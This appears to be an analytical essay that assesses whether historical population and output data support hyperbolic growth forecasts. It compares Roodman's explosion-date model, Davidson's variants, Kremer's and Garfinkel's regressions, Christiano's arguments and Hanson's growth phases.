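To test whether errors in the ancient data could distort the date, Roodman multiplied every output figure by e^(−h), which lowers the early figures a lot and the recent ones hardly at all. A second fit used e^h and raised them instead. These are the effects on three of the figures, in billions of dollars:

| Date | Lowered | Original | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
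| 10,000 BCE | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 1 CE | 37 | 78 | 166 |
| 1700 | 309 | 397 | 510 |

Output in 1 CE is 4.5 times as large in the second version as in the first, yet the explosion dates are only seven years apart. Davidson describes this test as pushing the figures to the tops and bottoms of their uncertainty ranges, but Roodman's lower version doesn't reach the bottom of the range for 1 CE. It reduces the estimate to a little under half, while HYDE's range goes down to a quarter.

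A more important limitation is that the test changes neighbouring figures by similar amounts, so ancient growth rates stay nearly the same. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, output grows by 0.039% a year in the original series, 0.041% in the lowered version and 0.036% in the raised one. The test has more effect between 1 and 1700 CE, when annual growth is 0.095% in the original series and ranges from 0.066% to 0.125% in the altered versions.

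Actual disagreements between compilers can change estimated growth far more. Replacing only the atlas's population for 5000 BCE with HYDE's would make estimated growth before that date seven times as fast. Roodman's test doesn't cover this kind of change, because it never changes the figure for one benchmark year while leaving the others alone.

A single wrong benchmark might not move the date much either, because the random shocks in the model can account for the error. In the preferred fit, typical shocks to an economy the size of the one in 1 CE add up to roughly 21% over two centuries. Even the break-even figure of 237 million people for that year, 41% above Roodman's, could therefore be explained by two unusually good centuries followed by two unusually bad ones, without either period being extraordinary.

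Errors that affect a whole era are harder for the model to absorb. If the atlas's totals are too low for several centuries on either side of 1 CE but about right for 3000 BCE and 1500 CE, growth was faster before the Roman era and slower after it than the series shows. Changing one figure or scaling all the early ones doesn't test for this error, which is among the more likely ones in the data.

### Changing the series or the variable

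When both output series stop at 2000, De Long's gives an explosion date of 2022, which has already passed and is nine years earlier than the date from Roodman's.

De Long's figures move the projected explosion nine years earlier, even though they lower B from 0.60 to 0.52, which by itself would delay it. By the date formula, growth on the curve in 2000 must therefore be higher with De Long's figures, at roughly 9% a year instead of 5%. If Roodman used the version with extra growth since 1800 to account for new kinds of goods, the shift may have more to do with modern goods than with ancient incomes.

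Among Roodman's alternative data sets, the scaled versions moved the projected date by less than five years, but De Long's series moved it by five years or more. Davidson wrongly reports that none of them moved it that much.

Switching from output to population delays the median projected date by 128 years. The population fit's standard error of 48 years implies a 95% range from about 2080 to 2270. The two series differ mainly in the modern era, when incomes rose and families became smaller. The choice between them depends on whether people or production drives new ideas. Roodman prefers output because he considers it the better measure of a society's capacity to innovate.

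The two fits to output per person are poor. Both start from 10,000 BCE, and in both, more than half of the simulated histories reach infinite income before 6600 BCE. Roodman attributes the high values of B in these fits to how suddenly incomes took off a few centuries ago. The long flat stretch before that is mostly an assumption, and the French series copies the world figures for 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Davidson cites these two fits as evidence that other data still imply explosive growth before 2100, but does not mention the population fit in that passage.

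### Standard errors and failed tests

The 95% range extends 16 years either side of the preferred date, from 2031 to 2063. Roodman counts measurement error as one source of this uncertainty, but it widens the range only if it makes the series look more erratic. If a region's true population rose and fell sharply for a thousand years, and a compiler who knew only the starting and ending figures assumed steady growth in between, the series would look smooth despite the large error. The fitted shocks would be smaller, and the standard errors would shrink.

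Many of the early figures are of this kind, including the atlas's steady doublings between 4000 and 1000 BCE. The standard errors also leave out mistakes shared by all the figures for an era, doubt about whether the model is right, and the effect of choosing different data. Of the four fits to output that differ only in start date and recent detail, one gives a date of 2073, ten years outside the preferred fit's range.

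Roodman also tested how well the model describes the data. For each figure, Roodman calculated the percentage of the model's predicted outcomes that fell below it. If the model is correct, these percentages should spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one should not help to predict the next. The table gives the probability of results at least as bad as the actual ones if the model were correct:

| Fit to output | Evenly spread | Unrelated to each other |
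|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly since 1950 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years since 1950 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly since 1950 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years since 1950 | 0.49 | 0.007 |

All four fits fail the second test, and the two with yearly data fail both. Roodman suspects that the other two pass the first test only because they have fewer observations, which makes a bad fit harder to detect. The population fit also passes the first test and fails the second.

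In the preferred fit, the percentages rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913 and then fall steadily from 1960. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the model can easily explain, and recent growth has been slower. When errors run in the same direction for decades, 35 observations contain less information than 35 independent ones, so the standard errors probably understate the true uncertainty.

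### Fits that stop at earlier dates

To see what the model would have predicted at the time, Roodman refitted it to the figures before each date and compared its prediction with the figure for that date. The prediction for 1820, for example, used only data up to 1700.

For dates before about 1500, the computer often failed to find a best fit, probably because there were too few figures. With Roodman's series, a forecaster in 800 CE would have had 15 output figures and might well have got no date, although von Foerster and colleagues thought Charlemagne could have roughly predicted their doomsday.

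The later fits missed in the same direction for long periods. Output in 1820 was higher than 95% of the outcomes predicted from data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits by then included data from the early industrial revolution. If the model were right, the chance of any given three figures all being above the 90th percentile would be one in a thousand. According to Davidson, the four figures from 1990 to 2019 were all low, between the 20th and 30th percentiles.

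Roodman used these fits to judge how surprising each new figure was, and gave an explosion date, 2031, only for the fit that stops at 2000. For population, Kremer estimated B at 1.03, but at 1.22 when the series stopped in 1960, just before world fertility began to fall. In both cases, leaving out the recent slowdown makes growth look more explosive.

Davidson compared the current slowdown with earlier pauses in Roodman's series to judge whether it might be temporary. The economy grew slowly between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, becoming 1.7 times as large, and did not grow at all between 1200 and 1400. Since 1970 it has become 5.4 times as large without growth speeding up. The recent pause is shorter in years but covers much more economic expansion, which Davidson takes as weak evidence that it has a systematic cause. In the richest countries, growth has not sped up for about 120 years, while their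 economies have become 10 to 15 times as large. The comparison with antiquity is shaky, though, because the length and depth of the ancient pause depend on the atlas's figures.

### Starting from actual growth

Davidson's dates are for the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, a few years before the curve reaches infinity. For Roodman's preferred model, the median date is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

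Davidson objected that the model implies growth of about 7% in 2020, more than double the actual rate, and built a variant that starts from the actual rate. In the variant, growth in each period depends partly on growth in the previous one, so a slow decade makes the next likely to be slow too. This addresses the problem Roodman's second test exposed, although Davidson calls the variant less theoretically principled.

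The variant's median is 2082, almost 40 years later than in Roodman's model. This is close to the 2081 that the date formula gives with the actual growth rate of 2019. The 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870. Its early end is nearly the same as in Roodman's model, but its late end is eight centuries later. Davidson puts more weight on this version as a projection from past data alone.

Davidson also tried giving old data less weight because they may be less relevant, even if they are accurate. Growth may have worked differently in 3000 BCE, for example. The discount depends on the size of the economy rather than the number of years, and each halving of output cuts the weight by roughly a tenth. If the figure for 2000 has a weight of 1, the figure for 1940 has a weight of 0.73, the figure for 1820 has 0.53 and the figure for 3000 BCE has 0.23. Roodman, by contrast, gives the 1820 figure almost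 full weight because it is fairly reliable.

Discounting pre-modern data moves the median to about 2090. Davidson calls this a delay of another 15 years, although 2090 is only about eight years after 2082. The model still gives a 10% chance of growth above 30% by 2040. Davidson admits that the discount may be an awkward compromise. If population no longer grows when output does, and AI cannot replace workers, even a reduced weight on pre-modern data may be too high.

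Reweighting the data affects the variant's projected date less than the assumption about when AI can raise growth. If AI cannot raise growth until three decades from now, Davidson would add about 30 years to the variant's median, moving it to around 2110.

### Starting the data later

A harsher test is to remove the early data altogether. Davidson fitted Roodman's original model to output series that began in 10,000 BCE, 2000 BCE, 1 CE, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800. Every version eventually reached 30% growth, but the later the data began, the later this happened. The model's estimated chance of such growth by 2100 was above 50% only for the series that began in 1300 or earlier.

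Removing old data delays the projected date because it gives the recent slowdown more influence. World output grew by about 4.6% a year in the 1950s and 3.5% a year in the 2010s, when the economy was 14 times as large. A fit to those decades alone would show the growth rate falling as the economy gets larger, so B would be negative and there would be no explosion date. The slow growth of earlier centuries makes the overall slope positive.

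This qualifies the claim that the date does not depend on early data. It changes little if the early figures are wrong in the ways Roodman tested, but it does depend on including some of them. In Roodman's series, only three output figures separate a start in 1300 from a start in 1600:

| Year | Output (billions of dollars) | Source of the population figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 198 | McEvedy and Jones |
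| 1400 | 190 | McEvedy and Jones |
| 1500 | 274 | Maddison |

Roodman interpolated the incomes for 1300 and 1400, and part of the jump to 1500 comes from the change of sources. These three figures are better than those for 5000 BCE, but they are still a weak basis for deciding whether explosive growth is more likely than not this century.

### Other fits to the same figures

Several other researchers have fitted hyperbolas to long-run data, but they added little new information about the past. Roodman notes that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette in 2001, and Boris Dolgonosov in 2016, used De Long's output series. That series derives from the atlas through Kremer, so two such fits that give the same date don't independently confirm it, because both rest on the same guesses.

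These researchers, however, typically fitted a curve directly to the level of output or population in each year, whereas Roodman modelled each figure from the one before. In a fit to levels, a disaster such as the Black Death leaves the economy below the curve for a long time, and every later figure during that time counts as a separate error. In Roodman's model, the disaster is a single shock, and growth continues from the new level. The choice of method can matter as much as the data. Hanson's comparison hyperbola, which relies largely on De Long's figures, went to infinity in 2004, while Roodman's model puts the explosion in 2022 with De Long's series.

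In a passage that Roodman quotes, Johansen and Sornette wrote that the singularities in hyperbolic fits "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", not that output would become infinite. On that reading, a shift of a decade or two in the projected date matters less, but the argument still depends just as much on whether the data support a hyperbola.

Roodman considered a more nearly independent test, fitting the model separately to each continent's data from before 1500, when the continents had little contact, but the data were not good enough. Eurasia accounts for so much of the world total that fitting it alone changes little. The atlas has totals for the Americas at only seven dates between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and Roodman judged the African figures too weak as well.

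## Whether growth accelerated before the industrial era

Roodman still assumed a hyperbola each time he refit the model with different early data. If growth did not speed up as population and output rose in the thousands of years before industry, the modern rise may be a single transition from slow growth to fast. The long-run fit would then lose its support, even if its explosion date stayed steady across the refits.

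A single rise in the growth rate can look just like hyperbolic growth. Suppose population grew by 0.05% a year at every size until 1750, and by 1% a year after that. A typical modern population of 2 billion is 20 times larger than a typical early one of 100 million, and its growth rate is 20 times higher. These two points give a scale exponent B of exactly 1, even though the growth rate never depended on population size within either era. Any series that includes the industrial revolution is likely to give a positive B, so a test for earlier acceleration has to use only data from before it.

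### Kremer's regressions

Kremer compared 37 average population growth rates, for periods between 1 million BCE and 1990, with the population at the start of each period. His theory predicts a straight line through zero. In his fitted line, annual growth rises by 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people. The line passes very close to zero and accounts for 92% of the variation in growth. Starting the series in 200 BCE changes the slope only to 0.54, so the slope comes mainly from the later data.

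Kremer then estimated B instead of assuming that it was 1:

| Last period starts in | Weighting | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | By length of period | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 1960 | By length of period | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| 1980 | None | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| 1960 | None | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The four estimates differ by more than their standard errors would explain, and Kremer advised treating them with caution. Roodman applied a different method to mostly the same population figures and got 0.56, about half as much.

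Kremer weighted long periods more heavily because random ups and downs average out over time. When he checked this assumption, the squared errors did shrink in proportion to the length of the period. The date made no further difference, so he saw little evidence that measurement error was much worse in early times. He explained that early growth was tiny, so even a large percentage error in it is small in absolute terms. Such errors have little effect on the slope of a line fitted to growth rates that reach 2% in modern times, but they matter for judging whether growth rose from 0.04% to 0.08% a year before the industrial era.

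Kremer also checked whether the errors were correlated from one period to the next. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which is near 2 when they are not, was 1.10 or 0.84 on the full series, depending on the weights, so the line missed in the same direction for several periods in a row. He suggested that the relationship might have changed around 200 BCE, and allowing for breaks then and in 1970 raised the statistic to 1.73. With the series cut off in 1960, he could also find a break in 1800, which he thought plausible because research may have become more productive. Growth in phases would produce such breaks, but with so few data points they could also be due to chance.

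Growth also rose with population in the world series by Deevey, Clark and Durand, and in the atlas's figures for Europe, China and India. But the three regional series run to 1975 and so include the modern rise, and Durand's series has only five growth rates.

Kremer knew that critics might attribute his result entirely to the industrial revolution. He replied that population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.073% a year from 1 to 1600. Ending the second period in 1600 raises its rate, because the sixteenth century had the fastest growth in the series up to that time. If the period ends in 1500, the rate is 0.061%.

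He also reran the regression on samples that ended at successively later dates. With the weights, growth rose significantly with population in every sample that ended after 4000 BCE. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because weighting each period by its length gives about 97% of the total weight to two periods before 25,000 BCE, when Deevey's population hardly grew. Those two periods hold the regression line near zero growth at a tiny population, so almost any growth among later farmers produces a positive slope. Without the weights, the relationship disappeared once the samples reached the start of the Roman Empire's decline, returned once they reached around 1000 CE, and disappeared again once they included the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

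Kremer worried that the atlas's compilers might have had a growth model in mind. He judged that their model differed from his, because it had bursts of growth followed by pauses. He also thought that any smoothing they did would favour exponential growth. His point about smoothing was reasonable, but he didn't mention that they had chosen their low figure for 1 CE partly to fit a rising curve.

### Garfinkel's regression up to 1700

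In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel tested the pre-industrial period separately and found very little support for hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel argues that the data are unreliable, since Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph, and that the figures hardly show acceleration even if one accepts them.

Garfinkel's regression on population up to 1700 gives a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range is consistent with either exponential or mild hyperbolic growth, but it excludes Kremer's value of 1. When Garfinkel added the figures to the regression one at a time, B did not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750.

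Weighting each growth rate by the length of its period made B significantly positive for most of the time before industry. But this depended mostly on one growth rate, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, B was again not significantly above 0 until roughly the industrial revolution. The atlas's figures, as Kremer lists them, show why:

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
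| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 | 0.069% |
| 3000–2000 BCE | 14 | 0.066% |
| 2000–1000 BCE | 27 | 0.062% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 0.122% |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.044% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.095% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 | 0.18% |

Population growth speeds up sharply in the first few rows of the table, then changes little for thousands of years. Between 3000 BCE and 1000 CE, population rose 19-fold. Growth should therefore have become 19 times as fast if B were 1, or five times as fast if B were 0.55. But growth from 1000 to 1500 was only 1.4 times as fast as in the third millennium BCE, which implies a B of about 0.12. The table can't establish a low B either, because the three nearly equal rates between 4000 and 1000 BCE all come from one guess about doubling.

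Garfinkel considered the archaeological series better grounded and thought they were weak evidence against hyperbolic growth. Many of the published radiocarbon curves show a short, steep rise followed by a level stretch or a decline. The researchers who published them often link the rise to the start of intensive farming. Over the few thousand years around such a rise, the growth rate was typically close to the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. Garfinkel relied on published graphs and summary statistics and did not analyse the radiocarbon dates statistically.

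Christiano distrusts the radiocarbon series as a measure of changes in growth when people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind. Christiano also fitted curves to simulated growth that accelerated smoothly apart from random shocks, and found that two separate exponentials often fitted a single simulated history well even though no new phase had begun. Garfinkel allowed that researchers might have chosen the starting dates of intensive farming after seeing the curves, and gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series provide almost no evidence on whether growth accelerated before the industrial era.

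### Christiano's 13,000-fold calculation

Christiano accepts that the population figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show acceleration, but objects to a regression on growth rates over short periods, which are noisier still. It is better, on this view, to compare long stretches of time. If the world grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, then by 1 CE it would have grown by a factor of

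5^(10,000/1,700) = about 13,000

In Roodman's series, world output grows about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, from $78 billion to $397 billion. At the same growth rate, output would have increased by a factor of about 13,000 between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which means it would have started at only $6 million. That is enough to keep about 15,000 people at subsistence, too few for a population that already lived on six continents. If the fivefold figure is right, growth must therefore have been slower before 1 CE than after it.

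The exponent magnifies any error in the later growth. Christiano pointed out that if the world only doubled between 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a rise of about 100-fold before 1 CE, which is far more plausible. Other compilers' population figures give results of that order:

| Source | Growth, 1 to 1500 | Rise before 1 CE at the same rate | Implied population in 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
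| McEvedy and Jones | 2.5-fold | 450-fold | 0.4 million |
| Maddison | 1.9-fold | 73-fold | 3.1 million |
| Biraben | 1.8-fold | 51-fold | 5 million |
| United Nations (1999) | 1.7-fold | 30-fold | 10 million |

Of the four sources, only the atlas makes a constant growth rate look impossible. With the other three, a constant rate implies a population within Thomlinson's range of 1 to 10 million. The result is sensitive to the population estimate for 1 CE, for which the break-even value is about 237 million.

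The starting date matters just as much, because few people farmed in 10,000 BCE. Someone who believes in separate phases would not expect growth at the farming-era rate from then on. In the atlas, population grew 34-fold from 5000 BCE to 1 CE. At the growth rate of 1 to 1700 CE, it would have grown 43-fold over the same period, which is not very different. (The gap is wider for output, because Maddison estimates that incomes rose after 1000.) The calculation therefore shows at most that growth sped up after 10,000 BCE, which both sides accept. It does not show that growth kept speeding up among farmers.

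Garfinkel answered that a stretch of faster growth could also be chance, and that with accurate data it would be better to run a regression that allows for both kinds of growth and for noise. Christiano, who was more interested in forecasting, argued that if accelerations tend to come after a certain number of doublings, one should look a few doublings ahead from each date, however many years they take. This method gives more weight to recent centuries, which contain most of the doublings. Neither method can make up for information missing from the early figures.

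### What to believe without good data

Christiano argues that discarding the figures for the years 1 to 1500 would remove one piece of evidence for acceleration and also one of the main pieces against it, the slow growth of the first millennium. People would then have to rely on their prior beliefs, which Christiano thinks should favour continuous acceleration. It has fewer adjustable parameters than a series of phases, and growth did accelerate after 1500, when the data are better. Phases seem natural mainly because people already think of farming and industry as revolutions.

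Garfinkel replied that the data after 1500 don't help much. If the world economy passed from one phase to another over a few centuries, its growth rate would rise throughout the transition, so the data shouldn't be expected to fit a neat sum of exponentials. World population figures are also partly guesswork until 1800 or later. And potatoes and maize from the Americas probably gave populations across the Old World a one-time boost after 1500.

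Garfinkel also gave weight to economic historians, most of whom seem to describe industrialisation as a break with the past. Before it, nearly all energy came from plants, animals, wind and water, which limited how much each person could produce. Britain also made far more of the key inventions than China, which had something like 30 times as many people. That would be surprising if the number of potential inventors were the main cause.

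Christiano regards a gap of a few centuries between Europe and China as ordinary noise in a model that covers ten thousand years. Farming and industrial economies differ in many ways, but a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely unless they all changed together. Garfinkel thinks they did, within the same few centuries, even if no one has satisfactorily explained why.

The historians' evidence counts against a model in which only population size matters. It is weaker evidence against a hyperbolic model with large random shocks, because those shocks could cause industry to begin in an unexpected place or several centuries late. But early history can do less to confirm a model that allows for larger shocks.

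### Roodman on B and on errors

Garfinkel's draft mostly tested whether B was 1, and Roodman replied that the important question is whether it is above 0. Garfinkel agreed and said that, with accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 CE and a realistic treatment of shocks, B should not be significantly below 0.5. The range from the regression up to 1700 reaches about that value, so even taken at face value, the regression does not clearly fail this standard.

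Roodman also complained that most people who compare growth curves never say what kind of errors they expect. Without that, one could draw any curve through the population figures and call every miss an error. To compare models fairly, a researcher has to state how large the errors should be and whether they are correlated, then work out which model makes the data more probable. Kremer checked his errors, but Hanson offered no error model.

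Garfinkel also conceded that the regression assumed normally distributed errors and that Roodman's method might have given a different answer. But because the data were so poor, Garfinkel would not put much weight on a result that depended on the choice of error model. For the same reason, the regression had hardly affected Garfinkel's own opinion.

They also disagreed about which data should count. Garfinkel wanted to know whether population growth explains the industrial revolution. For that question, the earlier centuries are nearly all that matters, because every theory has to explain the later rise. Garfinkel saw no reason to leave out modern data when forecasting. Roodman pointed out that economists were partly trying to explain modern growth when they developed the theory that more people produce more inventions, so modern evidence bears on it too.

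Even clear evidence that growth accelerated before the industrial era would not show whether it was hyperbolic. Roodman describes a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee in which population and technology speed each other up, and growth can keep accelerating forever without becoming infinite at a finite date.

### Hanson's phases

The main alternative to the hyperbola is Hanson's sequence of exponential phases. His sum of four exponentials has doubling times of 230,000 years for hunting, 860 years for farming, 58 years for a phase with no obvious name, and 15 years for industry. Hanson thought the 58-year phase was probably there only to make the transition to industry gradual enough. A sum of three exponentials fitted visibly worse.

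Hanson preferred a version with three phases, in which an older part of the economy, x, and a newer part, y, combine as

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A larger a makes the change between phases more abrupt, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow. The three exponentials have six parameters and the two transitions have one each, so this version has eight, as many as the sum of four exponentials. It missed the data by 1.7% on average. The value of a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and only 0.094 for the change to industry, which was still under way in 2000.

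These numbers imply a growth rate for every year, which can be set beside the rate on Roodman's preferred hyperbola:

| Year | Hanson's three phases | Roodman's hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 BCE | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 1 CE | 0.08% | 0.16% |
| 1000 | 0.08% | 0.20% |
| 1300 | 0.08% | 0.27% |
| 1500 | 0.13% | 0.32% |
| 1700 | 0.47% | 0.40% |
| 1820 | 1.3% | 0.56% |
| 2000 | 5.0% | 4.9% |

Christiano said that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly. That is fair for a plain sum of exponentials, but not for Hanson's preferred version, in which the growth rate rises smoothly from 1500 to 2000, as it does in the hyperbolic model. This weakens Christiano's argument from the modern data. The two models disagree most clearly about the farming era, when the growth rate stays level in Hanson's model but increases several times over in the hyperbolic one.

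In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.04% a year from 1 to 1000 CE and by 0.17% a year from 1000 to 1500. The first rate is about half what Hanson's phases imply and a quarter or less of what Roodman's hyperbola implies. The second is above Hanson's rate and below the hyperbola's. This slightly favours Hanson's phases, but he fitted them to De Long's output figures, which include extra growth to account for new goods. The rates before 1500 also depend on the population estimate for 1 CE, which is disputed.

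Roodman objects that Hanson's model doesn't explain how the state of the economy determines its growth. Taken literally, the model implies that every phase has existed from the start, even while it was too small to notice. In 1 CE, the industrial part of the economy, with its doubling time of 6.3 years, would have been more than 300 doublings smaller than the rest, and so worth far less than a cent. Hanson suggests a more sensible reading, in which a faster way of growing becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size.

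Growth could accelerate again even if it came in phases rather than following a hyperbola. In the three-phase version, each new phase doubled roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, and another such jump would cut the doubling time to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. If the industrial part of the economy doubles as many times as hunting or farming did, the jump would come in 2067 or 2075. Roodman adds that a series of such jumps, each faster than the last, would also lead to a singularity.

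This forecast is based on very few cases. Hanson used three changes in growth speed, and one of them is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting, which is not really an economic transition. A different assumption about timing gave dates of 1976 and 1996. In a test on data up to 1900, the three-phase model predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but it actually grew 37-fold. Hanson writes in the abstract only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new phase within the next century. According to Cold Takes, there is no very strong reason to expect phases to follow a regular pattern, but Hanson's extrapolation is still a reasonable best guess. Garfinkel thinks that the count of past jumps alone, which is two, should make at least one further jump more likely than not.

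Another possibility is that the percentage growth rate falls between jumps. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by fixed amounts instead of fixed percentages, and that the size of those amounts changed between periods in the distant past. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also found strong evidence for additive growth. Under this pattern, the percentage rate falls until something makes the fixed amounts larger. These findings are about productivity, though, and population or total output could behave differently.

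### Without the data before 1500

Discarding every figure before 1500 affects the arguments very unevenly:

| Argument | Without data before 1500 |
|---|---|
| Kremer's B of about 1 | Stands, but describes only modern growth |
| Garfinkel's regression up to 1700 | Falls |
| Garfinkel's claim that early growth is largely unknown | Stands |
| Radiocarbon evidence of bursts and pauses | Falls |
| Christiano's 13,000-fold calculation | Falls |
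| Christiano's preference for the simpler model | Stands, but as a starting assumption |
| Roodman's points about B and errors | Stand |
| Hanson's farming phase | Falls |

Kremer's estimate of B hardly depends on data from early history. In his table, population was 425 million in 1500 and grew by 0.25% a year over the next century. In 1960 it was 3,019 million and grew by 2.0% a year over the next decade. Population was 7.1 times as large and grew 8.1 times as fast, so these two dates alone give a B of 1.07. A single transition to industry could produce the same value.

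Average population growth must have been much slower before 1500 than after it, even if all earlier estimates are ignored. In the atlas, population grew by 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700. Counting back from 425 million in 1500 at that rate leaves less than one person in 10,000 BCE. Half that rate leaves about 13,000 people, which is still far too few. This calculation can't show whether the growth rate rose gradually over thousands of years or only shortly before 1500.

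The lack of early data weakens Hanson's forecast more than it weakens the model. Another jump in growth is still possible, but without that data nobody can say how much faster farming economies grew than hunting ones or how long each phase lasted, so there is no pattern from which to predict the jump's speed or date.

Kremer had one more test, which uses differences between places instead of changes over time. Rising seas at the end of the Ice Age cut off several inhabited regions from one another. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have been ahead when Europeans reached the Americas, and they were:

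| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The Old World also had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Kremer calculated that four regions would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24. Far higher estimates for the Americas would not change the ranking. But four regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Over half of Australia, for instance, is desert.

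The test also supports the general idea that larger populations grow faster more than it supports Kremer's equation. His model matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if population raises growth more than six times as strongly as it does in his regressions. With that stronger effect, the model predicts about 2 million people in the Americas, where the atlas gives 14 million. Larger regions would also pull ahead under the phase model if, as Hanson suggests, new ways of growing become possible only above a certain size.
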